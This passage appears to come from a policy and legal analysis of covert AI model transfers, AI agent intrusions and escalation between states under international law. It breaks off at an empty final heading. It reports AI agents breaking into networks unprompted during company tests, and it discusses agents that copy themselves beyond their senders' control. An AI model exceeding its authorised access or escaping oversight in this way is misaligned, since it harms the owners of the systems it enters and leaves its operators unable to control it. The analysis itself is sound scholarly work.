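No general rule of international law forbids peacetime espionage. Nearly every state with the means spies on others, and states usually respond to foreign spying by protesting, expelling diplomats or prosecuting the spies under national law. Rule 32 of the Tallinn Manual therefore treats cyber espionage as lawful in itself, though the method may break another rule. For example, if a spy crashes a server while copying files, the crash can violate sovereignty.

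Governments are sometimes open about spying on each other. In September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, implied that US agencies were spying on Beijing, according to CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026). In a breach discovered in 2015, hackers took the background-investigation records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. US officials suspected China, and a former head of the CIA and NSA called the theft "honorable espionage work".

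Kurosaki thinks model weights are different because they are a capability in themselves, whereas the personnel records contained information about American capabilities. That difference is a good reason for states to want a new rule, but it does not show that they already have one. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Few secrets have conferred more capability, but Britain prosecuted Fuchs as a spy, and the theft did not lead to a general ban on espionage.

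If all unauthorised access violates sovereignty, the traditional view is wrong, at least for remote intrusions. Under the African Union's position, a foreign intelligence service breaks the law by entering the network, whatever it does there.

### Whose act it was

Attribution has a factual part and a legal part. Investigators first have to find out who carried out the operation, which for a copied model involves the technical evidence described earlier. The law then determines whether that person's conduct counts as the conduct of a state.

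Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility covers state organs, such as the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Under Article 7, the state remains responsible when its officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions. It is not responsible for what they do in a purely private capacity, and a government can use this exception as a defence. In the CCDCOE exercise *Scenario 05*, a state accused of hacking foreign companies replies that its soldiers were acting on their own outside working hours.

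Article 8 covers private persons who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ found that American funding, training and supplies for the contra rebels did not make the United States responsible for all their acts. Such responsibility would have required effective control of the particular operations. A government that finances an AI laboratory is therefore not automatically responsible if the laboratory steals a model. Knowing about the theft would not be enough either. In their advisory on Chinese distillation, the American agencies said only that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

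Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for conduct after the fact by acknowledging it and adopting it as its own. A ministry that quietly uses a stolen model has probably not met this test, because it would have to endorse the theft itself.

Using an AI system does not change these tests. Schmitt explains that if a military unit launches an autonomous operation, the state is responsible for it whether or not the unit could have predicted what happened. The unit acts through the agent, much as it would through a missile.

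When a private company's AI agent enters a foreign network unprompted, its actions usually cannot be attributed to a state. The company is not a state organ, and no government instructed it to enter the network or controlled the operation. The company did not decide to enter either, so there is no company decision to attribute to a government. The OpenAI agent in the Medicare breach fits this description. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* likewise concludes that agents' actions are not directly attributable to a state.

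According to the International Law Commission's commentary on Article 8, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private party does not generally take on the risk that they will be carried out unlawfully. But the state may still be responsible if the unlawful act was incidental to the task or if the state had effective control. If a defence ministry hires a company to find an enemy's servers with an agent, and the agent breaks into a neutral country's network during the search, the ministry would struggle to treat the intrusion as an unrelated accident.

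### Due diligence

A state may be responsible for failing to stop an operation that originated in its territory, even when the act itself is not attributable to a state. The Corfu Channel case, decided in 1949, arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The ICJ did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but concluded that it must have known about them and should have warned the ships. The court cited every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

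The Tallinn Manual applies this duty to cyber operations that have serious adverse consequences for another state and affect its rights. If the state of origin knows or should have known about the operation, it must take the measures that are feasible in the circumstances. It can comply even if those measures fail. Most of the manual's experts did not think the duty required states to monitor their networks or to prevent operations in general.

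Just Security reads the duty more broadly. It writes that international law "arguably" requires states to take care in allowing companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory, and to seek to prevent or mitigate harm abroad, including harm to private companies and individuals, from both malfunctions and misuse.

States differ on whether they have a binding due diligence obligation in cyberspace. A 2015 UN report includes similar wording, but as a voluntary norm. France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands say they do have such an obligation. New Zealand said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced, and Britain thinks there is not enough state practice to establish a specific rule. The United States wrote in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and belief in a legal duty needed to establish a general obligation. The duty is therefore weakest for the United States, where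 many of the leading AI companies are based.

Even if the United States accepted the duty, a breach would be hard to establish in the Medicare case. OpenAI itself did not discover the intrusion until August, and there is no sign that the US government knew earlier. A company's knowledge is not automatically its government's. But after the disclosures of 2026, a government can no longer claim to be surprised that such tests can go wrong. The legal dispute would be about whether that general knowledge is enough, or whether the government must know about a particular operation. Coco and Dias, writing on due diligence and AI, note that AI decisions are often unpredictable, so a government will rarely know about a particular operation until somebody reports an intrusion in progress.

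A thief can also steal a state's own system and use it against others. CCDCOE's *Scenario 07* examines a case in which a state's hacking tools leak and another state later uses them in ransomware. It considers due diligence for the state that lost the tools, and sovereignty and intervention for the state that used them. A military AI model that leaked from a government network would raise the same issues. Careless storage alone would probably not breach due diligence, given its emphasis on knowledge, but the owner's position would be worse if it knew that attackers were using the model from its own territory and did nothing.

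### Intent and unpredictable systems

The Articles on State Responsibility contain no general requirement of intent, so whether intent matters depends on the rule in question. Genocide, for example, requires an intention to destroy a group. Schmitt concludes that a violation of sovereignty does not require intent, but that unlawful intervention does, because the state must be trying to deprive its target of a choice.

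He gives the example of a state that sends an autonomous program to map a foreign computer system. The state wants only information, but the program unexpectedly damages the system. If the damage is serious enough, the state has violated sovereignty even though it could not have foreseen the result. In another of his examples, a state steals vaccine research during a pandemic, and the laboratories shut down temporarily to check their data. The theft delays the vaccine, but the state has not intervened unlawfully because it did not mean to force a change in the other country's pandemic response.

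Van Benthem takes up the same problem in her October 2026 article. She describes the risk that a state could harm another's sovereignty through AI without intending to, knowing about it or even being able to predict the system's behaviour reliably. For example, a model that a state uses to defend its networks might mount an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. The incidents of 2026 involved companies' agents, but she warns that similar events may soon affect relations between states. She asks whether the obligations that protect sovereignty require intent or another mental element, and examines states' published positions. For this purpose, she assumes that the obligation to respect sovereignty exists and sets aside the British objection.

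That objection matters greatly for accidents. If the ban on intervention is the only relevant rule below the use of force, and it requires intent, a state could cause considerable unintended damage through an AI system without breaking that ban or the ban on the use of force. Chatham House cites the WannaCry ransomware as an example of indiscriminate knock-on effects that fit a sovereignty rule better than the ban on intervention.

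The argument for holding states responsible for harm they did not intend is that excusing it would leave an innocent victim to bear the loss, since a state that has not broken the law owes no reparation. Schmitt thinks this argument becomes stronger as states exercise less control over their systems. *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues that AI also strengthens a trend towards judging conduct by its effects, because a system's opacity can make anyone's state of mind impossible to establish.

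Others would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake, as human rights law and the law of armed conflict sometimes do. They argue that states defending themselves have to act on incomplete information. Schmitt regards the law as unsettled, but would reject this excuse for violations of sovereignty. A state could also plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made compliance impossible. But Article 23 excludes this plea if the state contributed to the situation or assumed the risk. A government would therefore have a weak case if it deployed an agent that it knew sometimes exceeded its instructions.

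### Protest, retorsion and countermeasures

An injured state can always protest. It can also use retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats, ending cooperation or imposing sanctions that break no treaty. Neither response requires a breach or legal attribution, so both are available even if the theft of a model was lawful espionage.

Countermeasures are acts that would be unlawful if they did not respond to another state's breach. They could include suspending a treaty obligation or disrupting a server abroad. They do not have to resemble the original breach or target the computers that the attacker used. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, several conditions apply:

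- Another state must have committed an unlawful act.
- The purpose must be to end the breach or obtain reparation, and punishment is not allowed.
- The harm must be proportionate to the injury and the rights at stake.
- The measure must not involve force, and its effects should be reversible as far as possible.
- The injured state must first call on the other to comply, announce the measure and offer to negotiate, except in urgent cases.

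France, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States all reject a strict duty to give notice of countermeasures, arguing that a warning could defeat them or reveal sensitive capabilities. This leaves room for an automatic response, but the state takes a legal risk. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that a state is responsible for countermeasures based on a mistaken assessment, even if the mistake was reasonable. On that view, a state whose AI system retaliated against the wrong country would be in breach of international law.

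Only states may take countermeasures, so an AI company that hacks back on its own cannot justify doing so as a countermeasure. States disagree on whether allies may take countermeasures on the victim state's behalf. Estonia has argued that they may, while France rejected this in 2019.

To delete a stolen model remotely, the source state would have to enter the receiving state's servers and destroy files there, which could itself violate sovereignty. If the source state regards the original theft as lawful espionage, it has no breach to respond to, and the deletion may be the first unlawful act in the dispute. Britain recognises no separate sovereignty rule, so it could more easily justify the deletion but could not describe the theft as a violation of sovereignty.

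### Necessity and self-defence

A state can invoke necessity when the attacker is unknown or is not a state. Article 25 allows a state to break an obligation if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states affected. A state cannot rely on necessity if it helped to cause the emergency.

Suppose an AI agent of unknown origin is shutting down hospitals from rented servers in a third country, whose government cannot be reached in time. The victim state could invoke necessity to disable the servers, even though the third country has done nothing wrong. Necessity would rarely justify deleting stolen weights. Kurosaki points out that a hidden compromise does not fit easily with the requirement of imminent peril.

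Force in self-defence requires an armed attack under Article 51 of the UN Charter. The ICJ reserves this term for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, although the United States holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. A cyber operation that kills people or destroys equipment on a large scale could qualify. France has said that considerable economic damage might be enough. Even by that standard, copying a model is unlikely to qualify, because the owner can still use the original.

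Any force must also be necessary and proportionate. The Tallinn experts accepted that a reasonable mistake about the need for self-defence could excuse the use of force, but Schmitt notes that the ICJ seemed to conclude the opposite in its 2003 judgment on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms.

### The intrusion at the CIA and ODNI

An intrusion at US intelligence agencies that became public on 24 November 2026 shows how far a state's public response can be from a legal claim. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026) republished a New York Times report that the CIA and at least two other agencies had discovered a breach of an unclassified system for analysing public and commercial information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, said the breach had not disrupted any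 critical capabilities or classified systems. The CIA declined to comment.

By late November the United States had not publicly attributed the intrusion. According to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media*, CNN reported early signs that it came from China, but it was unclear whether the Chinese government was involved. Defence24's *CIA and ODNI intelligence systems hacked* (2026) reported that nobody had confirmed whether the intruders had stolen data. China's reply is poorly documented. DNA India's *Did China breach CIA, other US intelligence rings in AI-powered cyber attacks?* reported only that Beijing disputed the claims, and quoted no official.

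The suspicion of China rests partly on Artex, an AI hacking tool that the intruders are believed to have used. A Chinese engineer created it, but IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) describes it as open source, so anyone could have downloaded it. The FBI had warned on 13 November that malicious actors had been using it since at least August. The tool's origin is therefore weak evidence of who the intruders were, and no evidence that a state instructed them.

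Even a confirmed Chinese operation might not have broken international law as the United States interprets it. *CIA Cybersecurity Breach* (Santos, 2026) makes the general point that international law does not categorically prohibit peacetime espionage, so the legal consequences depend on the method, the effects and attribution. Reports of some disruption to the system could support a sovereignty claim, but a fault that the agencies quickly fixed would probably fall below the usual threshold.

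When the United States makes an accusation, it often acts through its own courts and police. CNA's *China rejects US hacking claims* (2026) reported that in August 2026 US law enforcement disrupted internet domains that it said Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used, and that China warned Washington against "smearing" it. These measures let a government respond without deciding what it thinks international law forbids.

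### Three hypothetical cases

Suppose a state's intelligence service copies a foreign company's model weights without damaging the company's servers. The service is a state organ, so attribution is simple once investigators have identified it. The theft violates sovereignty if any unauthorised access does, but probably not if a violation requires harmful effects. It is not an intervention, because it coerces nobody. The company's home state can protest, impose sanctions and bring criminal charges, but it cannot use force in self-defence. It can take countermeasures only if it is prepared to argue that the access itself was unlawful, an argument other states could later use against its own spies.

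**A state hides an agent in a foreign military network.** While the agent only reads messages, the legal position resembles that of the stolen weights. If the agent could also disable air defences, the victim has good reason to be alarmed, but on the effects-based view there is no violation until the agent causes harm. If the agent corrupts the radar software, it interferes with national defence, a governmental function, and the state that planted it is responsible even if the agent misinterpreted its instructions. The victim may remove the agent from its own network at any time and may take countermeasures once the other state has breached international law. If the agent switches off the radars to let bombers through, it is part of an armed attack, and the victim may use force in self-defence. Finding a dormant agent does not by itself prove that such an attack is imminent.

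**A company's agent breaks into another state's ministry unprompted.** During an internal test, the agent finds a weakness in the ministry's website and copies private files. The company's home state did not order or control the test, so the intrusion is not that state's act. Intent matters mainly under national criminal law. The ministry's government can protest, ask the company to stop the agent and preserve its logs, and open a criminal investigation. If the agent were about to cause grave harm and the company could not stop it, necessity might justify disabling the servers it runs on abroad. The government could lawfully take countermeasures against the home state only if that state had itself breached an international obligation. The best argument for a breach would be that the home state received a warning, could have made the company stop, and did nothing. Even then, copying some files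 may not be serious enough to trigger a duty of due diligence, and the home state may deny that it has such a duty.

### Neutral transit hosts in wartime

During an international armed conflict, a third state whose networks carry or run one side's AI system also has duties as a neutral. The main text is the Fifth Hague Convention of 1907, which was written with troops, supply convoys and telegraph cables in mind. The states at war may not move troops or munitions across neutral territory, and a neutral state must not allow them to. But Article 8 does not require it to stop them from using public or private telegraph and telephone cables, as long as it treats both sides equally (Article 9).

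By analogy, a neutral state need not inspect all internet traffic for a belligerent's model weights. Lawyers disagree about whether malicious code sent across a neutral network should count as munitions or ordinary communication, and weights for a targeting model would raise the same question. If the file is encrypted, the neutral state has little chance of finding out what it is carrying.

Suppose a belligerent rents servers in a neutral country and uses an AI model on them to select targets. Under the Tallinn Manual, a neutral state may not knowingly allow a belligerent to exercise its wartime rights from infrastructure on its territory. Once the neutral state learns of this use, it should do what it can to stop it, for example by ordering the data centre to suspend the account. If it fails to end a serious violation, the opposing side may take the steps necessary to counter it, including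 cyber operations against the servers.

A cloud company's ordinary sale of computing power to a belligerent is harder to classify. Article 7 of the Hague Convention does not oblige a neutral state to stop private firms from exporting arms or other military supplies. The company could argue that it is merely selling a product, but rented servers, unlike exported shells, stay on neutral territory while the belligerent uses them.

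## How a discovered transfer can escalate into conflict

Espionage between states rarely leads to armed conflict, but the discovery of a covert AI transfer could do so in four situations. The victim may fear that a rival has gained a decisive lead or soon will. It may find a hidden system that could be meant for either spying or attack. It may blame the wrong state. Or it may face an agent that keeps acting after its sender has lost control of it. No government has publicly used force over an AI transfer, so the evidence comes from older espionage cases, exercises and theory.

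### Fear of a decisive lead

Suppose a state discovers that a rival has copied its most capable model. If the government regards the model as a valuable commercial product, it will probably respond as it would to other industrial espionage. It may consider much riskier measures if it believes that the country with the best AI will soon be able to dominate the others.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI could give a state this kind of power. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to speed up every kind of military research. That research might produce a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure, sensors that locate nuclear submarines, or a missile defence that makes retaliation impossible. A rival that expects this has a reason to act while it still can. Hendrycks and colleagues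 note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

How far a government would go depends heavily on how much it values a lead in AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about the US response to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at any intellectual task. Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

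*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-writers, follows a theft from discovery to military moves. Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American model in early 2027. A monitoring system detects unusual traffic, and the company tells the White House. The president orders cyberattacks on the Chinese laboratory, but they do little damage because the laboratory has isolated its computers. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan. The scenario is fiction, not evidence of how governments would behave, but it illustrates a plausible danger that sabotage after a theft could worsen the crisis without undoing the theft.

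### A model of preventive action

A simple model shows when a preventive attack would look worthwhile to the state considering it. The state acts if

C + (1 − p)E < prL

where p is its belief that the transfer happened, L is the loss it fears, r is the share of L that acting would avert, C is the cost of acting (including likely retaliation), and E is the added cost of being wrong. The left side is the expected cost of acting and the right side the expected benefit. Solving for p gives the threshold above which the state acts:

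p > (C + E) / (rL + E)

The numbers below are purely illustrative, with C = 10 and E = 40 in each case.

| Feared loss L | Share averted r | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 0.42 |

When the feared loss rises from 100 to 400, the threshold falls from 36% to 11%. A state that puts the probability of a transfer at 12% would then act, even though by its own estimate there is an 88% chance that the accusation is false. Better forensic evidence would restrain such a state only if it lowered the estimate below 11%, and it is very hard to prove that no secret copy exists.

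The last row of the table applies once the rival has made copies. Suppose an attack has an independent 70% chance of destroying each copy, and one surviving copy is enough to run the model. With a single copy, r is 0.7 and the threshold for L = 400 is about 16%. With five copies, r falls to 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, and the threshold rises to 47%. With eleven copies, the threshold exceeds 1, so attacking would not be worthwhile even if the state were certain of the theft.

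Copies therefore weaken the case for sabotage, but they also create pressure to act before the thief makes them. A state that is too late might instead attack the data centres where the rival runs the model. If this brought r back to 0.7 but raised C to 60 and E to 200, the threshold would be 54%. The state would need much stronger evidence to justify the attack, and the consequences of a mistake would be far worse.

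The model includes only two options, acting and doing nothing. In practice a state can also secure its networks, impose sanctions, speed up its own research or wait for more evidence. If one of these would avert most of the loss with few drawbacks, L should include only the remaining loss. The model also leaves out the rival's decisions, but a rival that expects an attack may strike first.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the choices of the United States and China. In the simplest version, a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the two countries would achieve the highest economic growth by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable, even though repetition often helps players cooperate in games of this type. When Root adds shared dangers,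 such as misuse or AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, the two sides may have reason to cooperate on preventing the spread of the technology. These results depend on the assumed payoffs.

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game with human players about when competitors in the AI race might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down. The paper describes its observations from the early rounds as initial and offers hypotheses that still need testing.

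### Implants that could serve for spying or attack

Network defenders at a naval base find a hidden AI agent that has been reading maintenance records. The same access might also let it change the records or shut down the system that holds them. The defenders have to judge the agent's purpose, and they may not be able to infer it from what the agent has done so far.

If a spy and a saboteur would leave the same traces, the victim cannot tell from those traces which one the intruder is, so a government that already expects an attack will see preparations for one. An AI agent could be easier to interpret than ordinary malware if its model runs on the victim's machines, because investigators may find its instructions there in plain language. But an instruction to keep access and wait for orders would fit either spying or sabotage, and the sender could plant misleading instructions.

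Two Chinese hacking campaigns show the difference between preparing for disruption and spying. According to the security company Armis, Volt Typhoon, active since at least 2021, entered American power grids and communications networks, including some on Guam, an important US military hub. The hackers used the networks' own administrative tools to avoid detection. They kept their access so that they could disrupt power or communications in a crisis, rather than stealing data immediately. In the Salt Typhoon campaign, hackers entered American telecommunications companies, mainly to spy.

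The United States regarded Volt Typhoon as preparation for attack but responded with restraint. It published technical warnings, and the FBI removed the group's malware from hundreds of American routers under a court order, in an operation announced in January 2024. Restraint was possible because the United States could remove much of the threat at home, without entering foreign networks.

Removing an implant during a crisis is itself risky, because the sender learns that it is about to lose access it may have spent years acquiring and so has a reason to use that access while it can. If the implant is in an early-warning or nuclear command system, the victim also has a reason to act quickly, because it may fear that its weapons will not work when it needs them.

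Members of the US House of Representatives faced a version of this problem in an exercise run by the think tank CSIS on 21 July 2026. CSIS's *Red Kraken* explains that an AI agent simulated the Chinese side. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, the scenario begins in summer 2027 with a huge Chinese military exercise around Taiwan. US officials do not know whether China is trying to coerce, blockade or invade the island. Analysts suspect Chinese hackers of targeting American ports, railways and airports. Some attacks cause immediate disruption, while others seem intended to preserve access for later. The players had to decide which networks to defend first, and whether moving US forces would deter China or escalate the crisis.

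### Blame placed on the wrong state

A victim may trace an intrusion to a transit host and mistake it for the source. It may also blame the wrong party because it recognises a tool or model that anyone could have downloaded, or because the intruder planted misleading evidence. Such a mistake is most dangerous when it fits what the government already expects.

In February 1998, as the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into US military computers. Some of the traffic passed through the Middle East, and officials suspected Iraq. The intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had advised them. Twenty years later, Russian military hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware that contained false clues pointing to North Korea. The victims did not retaliate against the wrong country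 in either case, partly because investigators had time to check.

RAND tested how officials might reason before investigators have finished their work. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise, the first in spring 2025, in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through networks around the world.

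The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the cause was a rogue agent, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. The players thought these options were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as better protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Fear of further attacks made them favour more aggressive action.

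The exercise was about an attack that killed people, so it is weak evidence of how officials would react to a quiet theft. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. RAND designed the exercise to find out what players would need to know. Four runs are also too few to estimate how often a real government would choose the wrong response.

Other crisis games suggest that doubt can slow escalation. In a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), greater uncertainty about whether a government was behind a cyberattack made players respond more slowly and tentatively. Slow attribution also hampered players in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, which covers seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026. In the games' scenario, China exploits American anger about AI and job losses before physically attacking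 AI infrastructure.

These results do not rule out the danger of misplaced blame. A government that knows it is uncertain will probably hesitate. The greater risk comes from a government that is confident and wrong, or one so afraid that very little would prompt it to act.

### Agents that their senders cannot control

A state sends an AI agent into a foreign network to collect information. The agent copies itself to other machines, and the sender loses contact with it. When the agent starts causing damage, the victim demands that the sender stop it, and the sender answers that it cannot. The victim has little reason to believe this, because a state that had ordered the damage would say the same.

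The victim may not be much reassured even if it believes that the sender has lost control of the agent. An agent under a state's control will stop if the two governments reach an agreement, but an uncontrolled one may not. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that loses control of a powerful AI endangers every other state, which gives its rivals a reason to disable the project even if they accept that nobody intended harm.

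The sender may also hesitate to admit what has happened, because doing so would expose its operation and reveal something about the system, and might lead to claims for compensation. Yet the victim may need the sender's records and technical knowledge to contain the agent.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the two companies established the facts together, but Hugging Face announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) remarks that the incident did not fit a simple view of the rivalry with China, because the attacking model was American and the one that helped the defence was Chinese. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, it would have spent those days studying commands from American infrastructure, with no obvious reason to suspect an accident.

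The closest precedent for unintended spread is NotPetya, destructive malware that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017. It spread far beyond its apparent targets, disabling the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck and hitting some companies in Russia. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The United States and its allies publicly blamed Russia eight months later, and the United States imposed sanctions in March 2018. That was a mild response to so much damage, but NotPetya could not adapt, and the outbreak was largely over within days. A government would find it harder to wait eight months while an AI agent was still active and changing its methods.

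### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that states can use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because large AI projects are easy to sabotage. Hackers or insiders can corrupt the training, and missiles can reach the data centres. Moving the largest data centres underground would be very expensive and would make construction take three to five times as long.

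They give an example of an escalation ladder:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages; spying on their devices and offices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights; degrading training; making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants; deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
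| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres; threats to targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues place weight theft alongside sabotage on this ladder, above ordinary espionage, although it damages nothing. As the previous section explained, many governments would regard it as lawful spying. A state that thinks it is only spying could therefore provoke the response that its rival reserves for sabotage. To prevent such misunderstandings, Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to clarify the ladder in advance. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, stopping chip smuggling, and allowing inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

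Critics doubt that states could see enough of each other's work for MAIM to function. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges, so a state might miss a breakthrough or attack a harmless project by mistake. In their reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but say that this applies to any race for superintelligence. They propose inspections to improve visibility.

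Inspections need the cooperation of the states under suspicion, and covert transfers make observation harder. A state needs a large, visible data centre for months to train a leading model, but it can have a stolen one running within hours, with no earlier activity that satellites could detect.

Other critics say MAIM lacks red lines, meaning clear thresholds for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it has at least one, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. David Abecassis, one of the critics, objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. They add that deterrence can work without precise thresholds. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear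 response, and no rival has tested exactly where that line is.

Ambiguity may well deter an attack on a power grid, which both sides would recognise as extreme, but it is less helpful against the theft of weights, which states may attempt routinely. A red line at recursion does not settle what a state should do when it discovers a stolen copy that the thief has not yet used for anything dangerous.

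The RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and colleagues question whether the threat of sabotage would deter at all, since a state that gives up its AI project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the project were sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still push a determined rival towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. If the rival refuses all transparency, other states also learn something about its intentions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) remains sceptical, arguing that deterrence threatens military escalation and that a permanent halt is implausible because sabotage would only slow AI progress.

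MAIM is also less effective against dispersed copies of a model. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is easy because data centres are too large and hot for states to hide easily underground. This holds for training a new leading model, but not for running a copy of a finished one. Sabotage could therefore stop a thief from building a successor but leave the stolen model in use.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that MAIM would work as well as nuclear deterrence when nobody can be sure who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage deters whether or not the victim can identify the saboteur. But the victim may still retaliate, and if it doesn't know who sabotaged it, it is more likely to retaliate against the wrong state.

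### What Soviet nuclear espionage changed

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best historical case of a stolen strategic technology. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. The historian David Holloway estimated that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without spies, which puts the time saved at two or three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, is less sure that espionage saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked what the spies delivered, but he thinks it removed a lot of uncertainty. Two spies had independently supplied the plutonium design, which made it unlikely that the Americans had planted a false one.

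Even a small gain from atomic espionage may have had large effects. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South before the Soviet atomic test, but agreed in 1950. Some historians think that having the bomb made him more confident that the Americans would stay out. The communist victory in China and the withdrawal of US troops from South Korea also help to explain his decision, so nobody can say how much the espionage contributed to it.

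The discovery of the espionage did not lead to an attack. Western governments learned of it in stages, starting in September 1945, when a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Canada defected. The United States was then still the only nuclear power. The revelations increased distrust and may have reduced the already small chance of putting atomic energy under international control. In 1946 Congress restricted the sharing of nuclear information even with Britain, a wartime partner in the project. In April 1950 a major US policy review considered preventive war and rejected it.

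This record counts against the idea that a state with a decisive lead will fight to keep it. The comparison with AI is weaker on timing. Stolen bomb designs were useless without reactors and processing plants, which took the Soviet Union years to build, so American leaders had time to adjust. A state that already has the chips could use a stolen model the same day. Governments have sometimes attacked weaker countries' nuclear programmes, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and as Israel and the United States did in Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, unlike the United States and China today.

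### The muted response to cyber espionage

States have also responded mildly to most cyber espionage. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2025. In *Dark models*, Lee (2026) writes that officials and business people he met in Taiwan in July 2026 often mentioned the 2024 figure of 2.4 million, but without real alarm.

The response was similar when AI agents carried out the intrusion. The operation against Taiwan that the security firm Dream described used up to eight agents over four days in July 2026. They mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records before turning to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Dream could not determine which model the agents used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion but did not name a source.

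The United States has likewise relied on publicity and the courts. In August 2026 it seized the internet domains of Chinese contract hackers who had targeted NASA, the Senate and Department of Energy laboratories. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the government responded to the alleged distillation of American models with a public warning that called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted".

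This pattern is probably the best guide to how a government would respond to an ordinary theft of weights. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes cyber conflict as escalating within cyberspace "but not yet out of it". The "yet" matters because the restraint may depend on how little most operations have achieved. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) identifies three characteristics that have largely confined known cyber operations to tactical uses, and expects AI to change all three, though not equally. Governments have tolerated the theft of files because they expected to remain secure without them, but they might not tolerate the theft of a model they consider essential to their survival.

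### How a covert transfer could stabilise a rivalry

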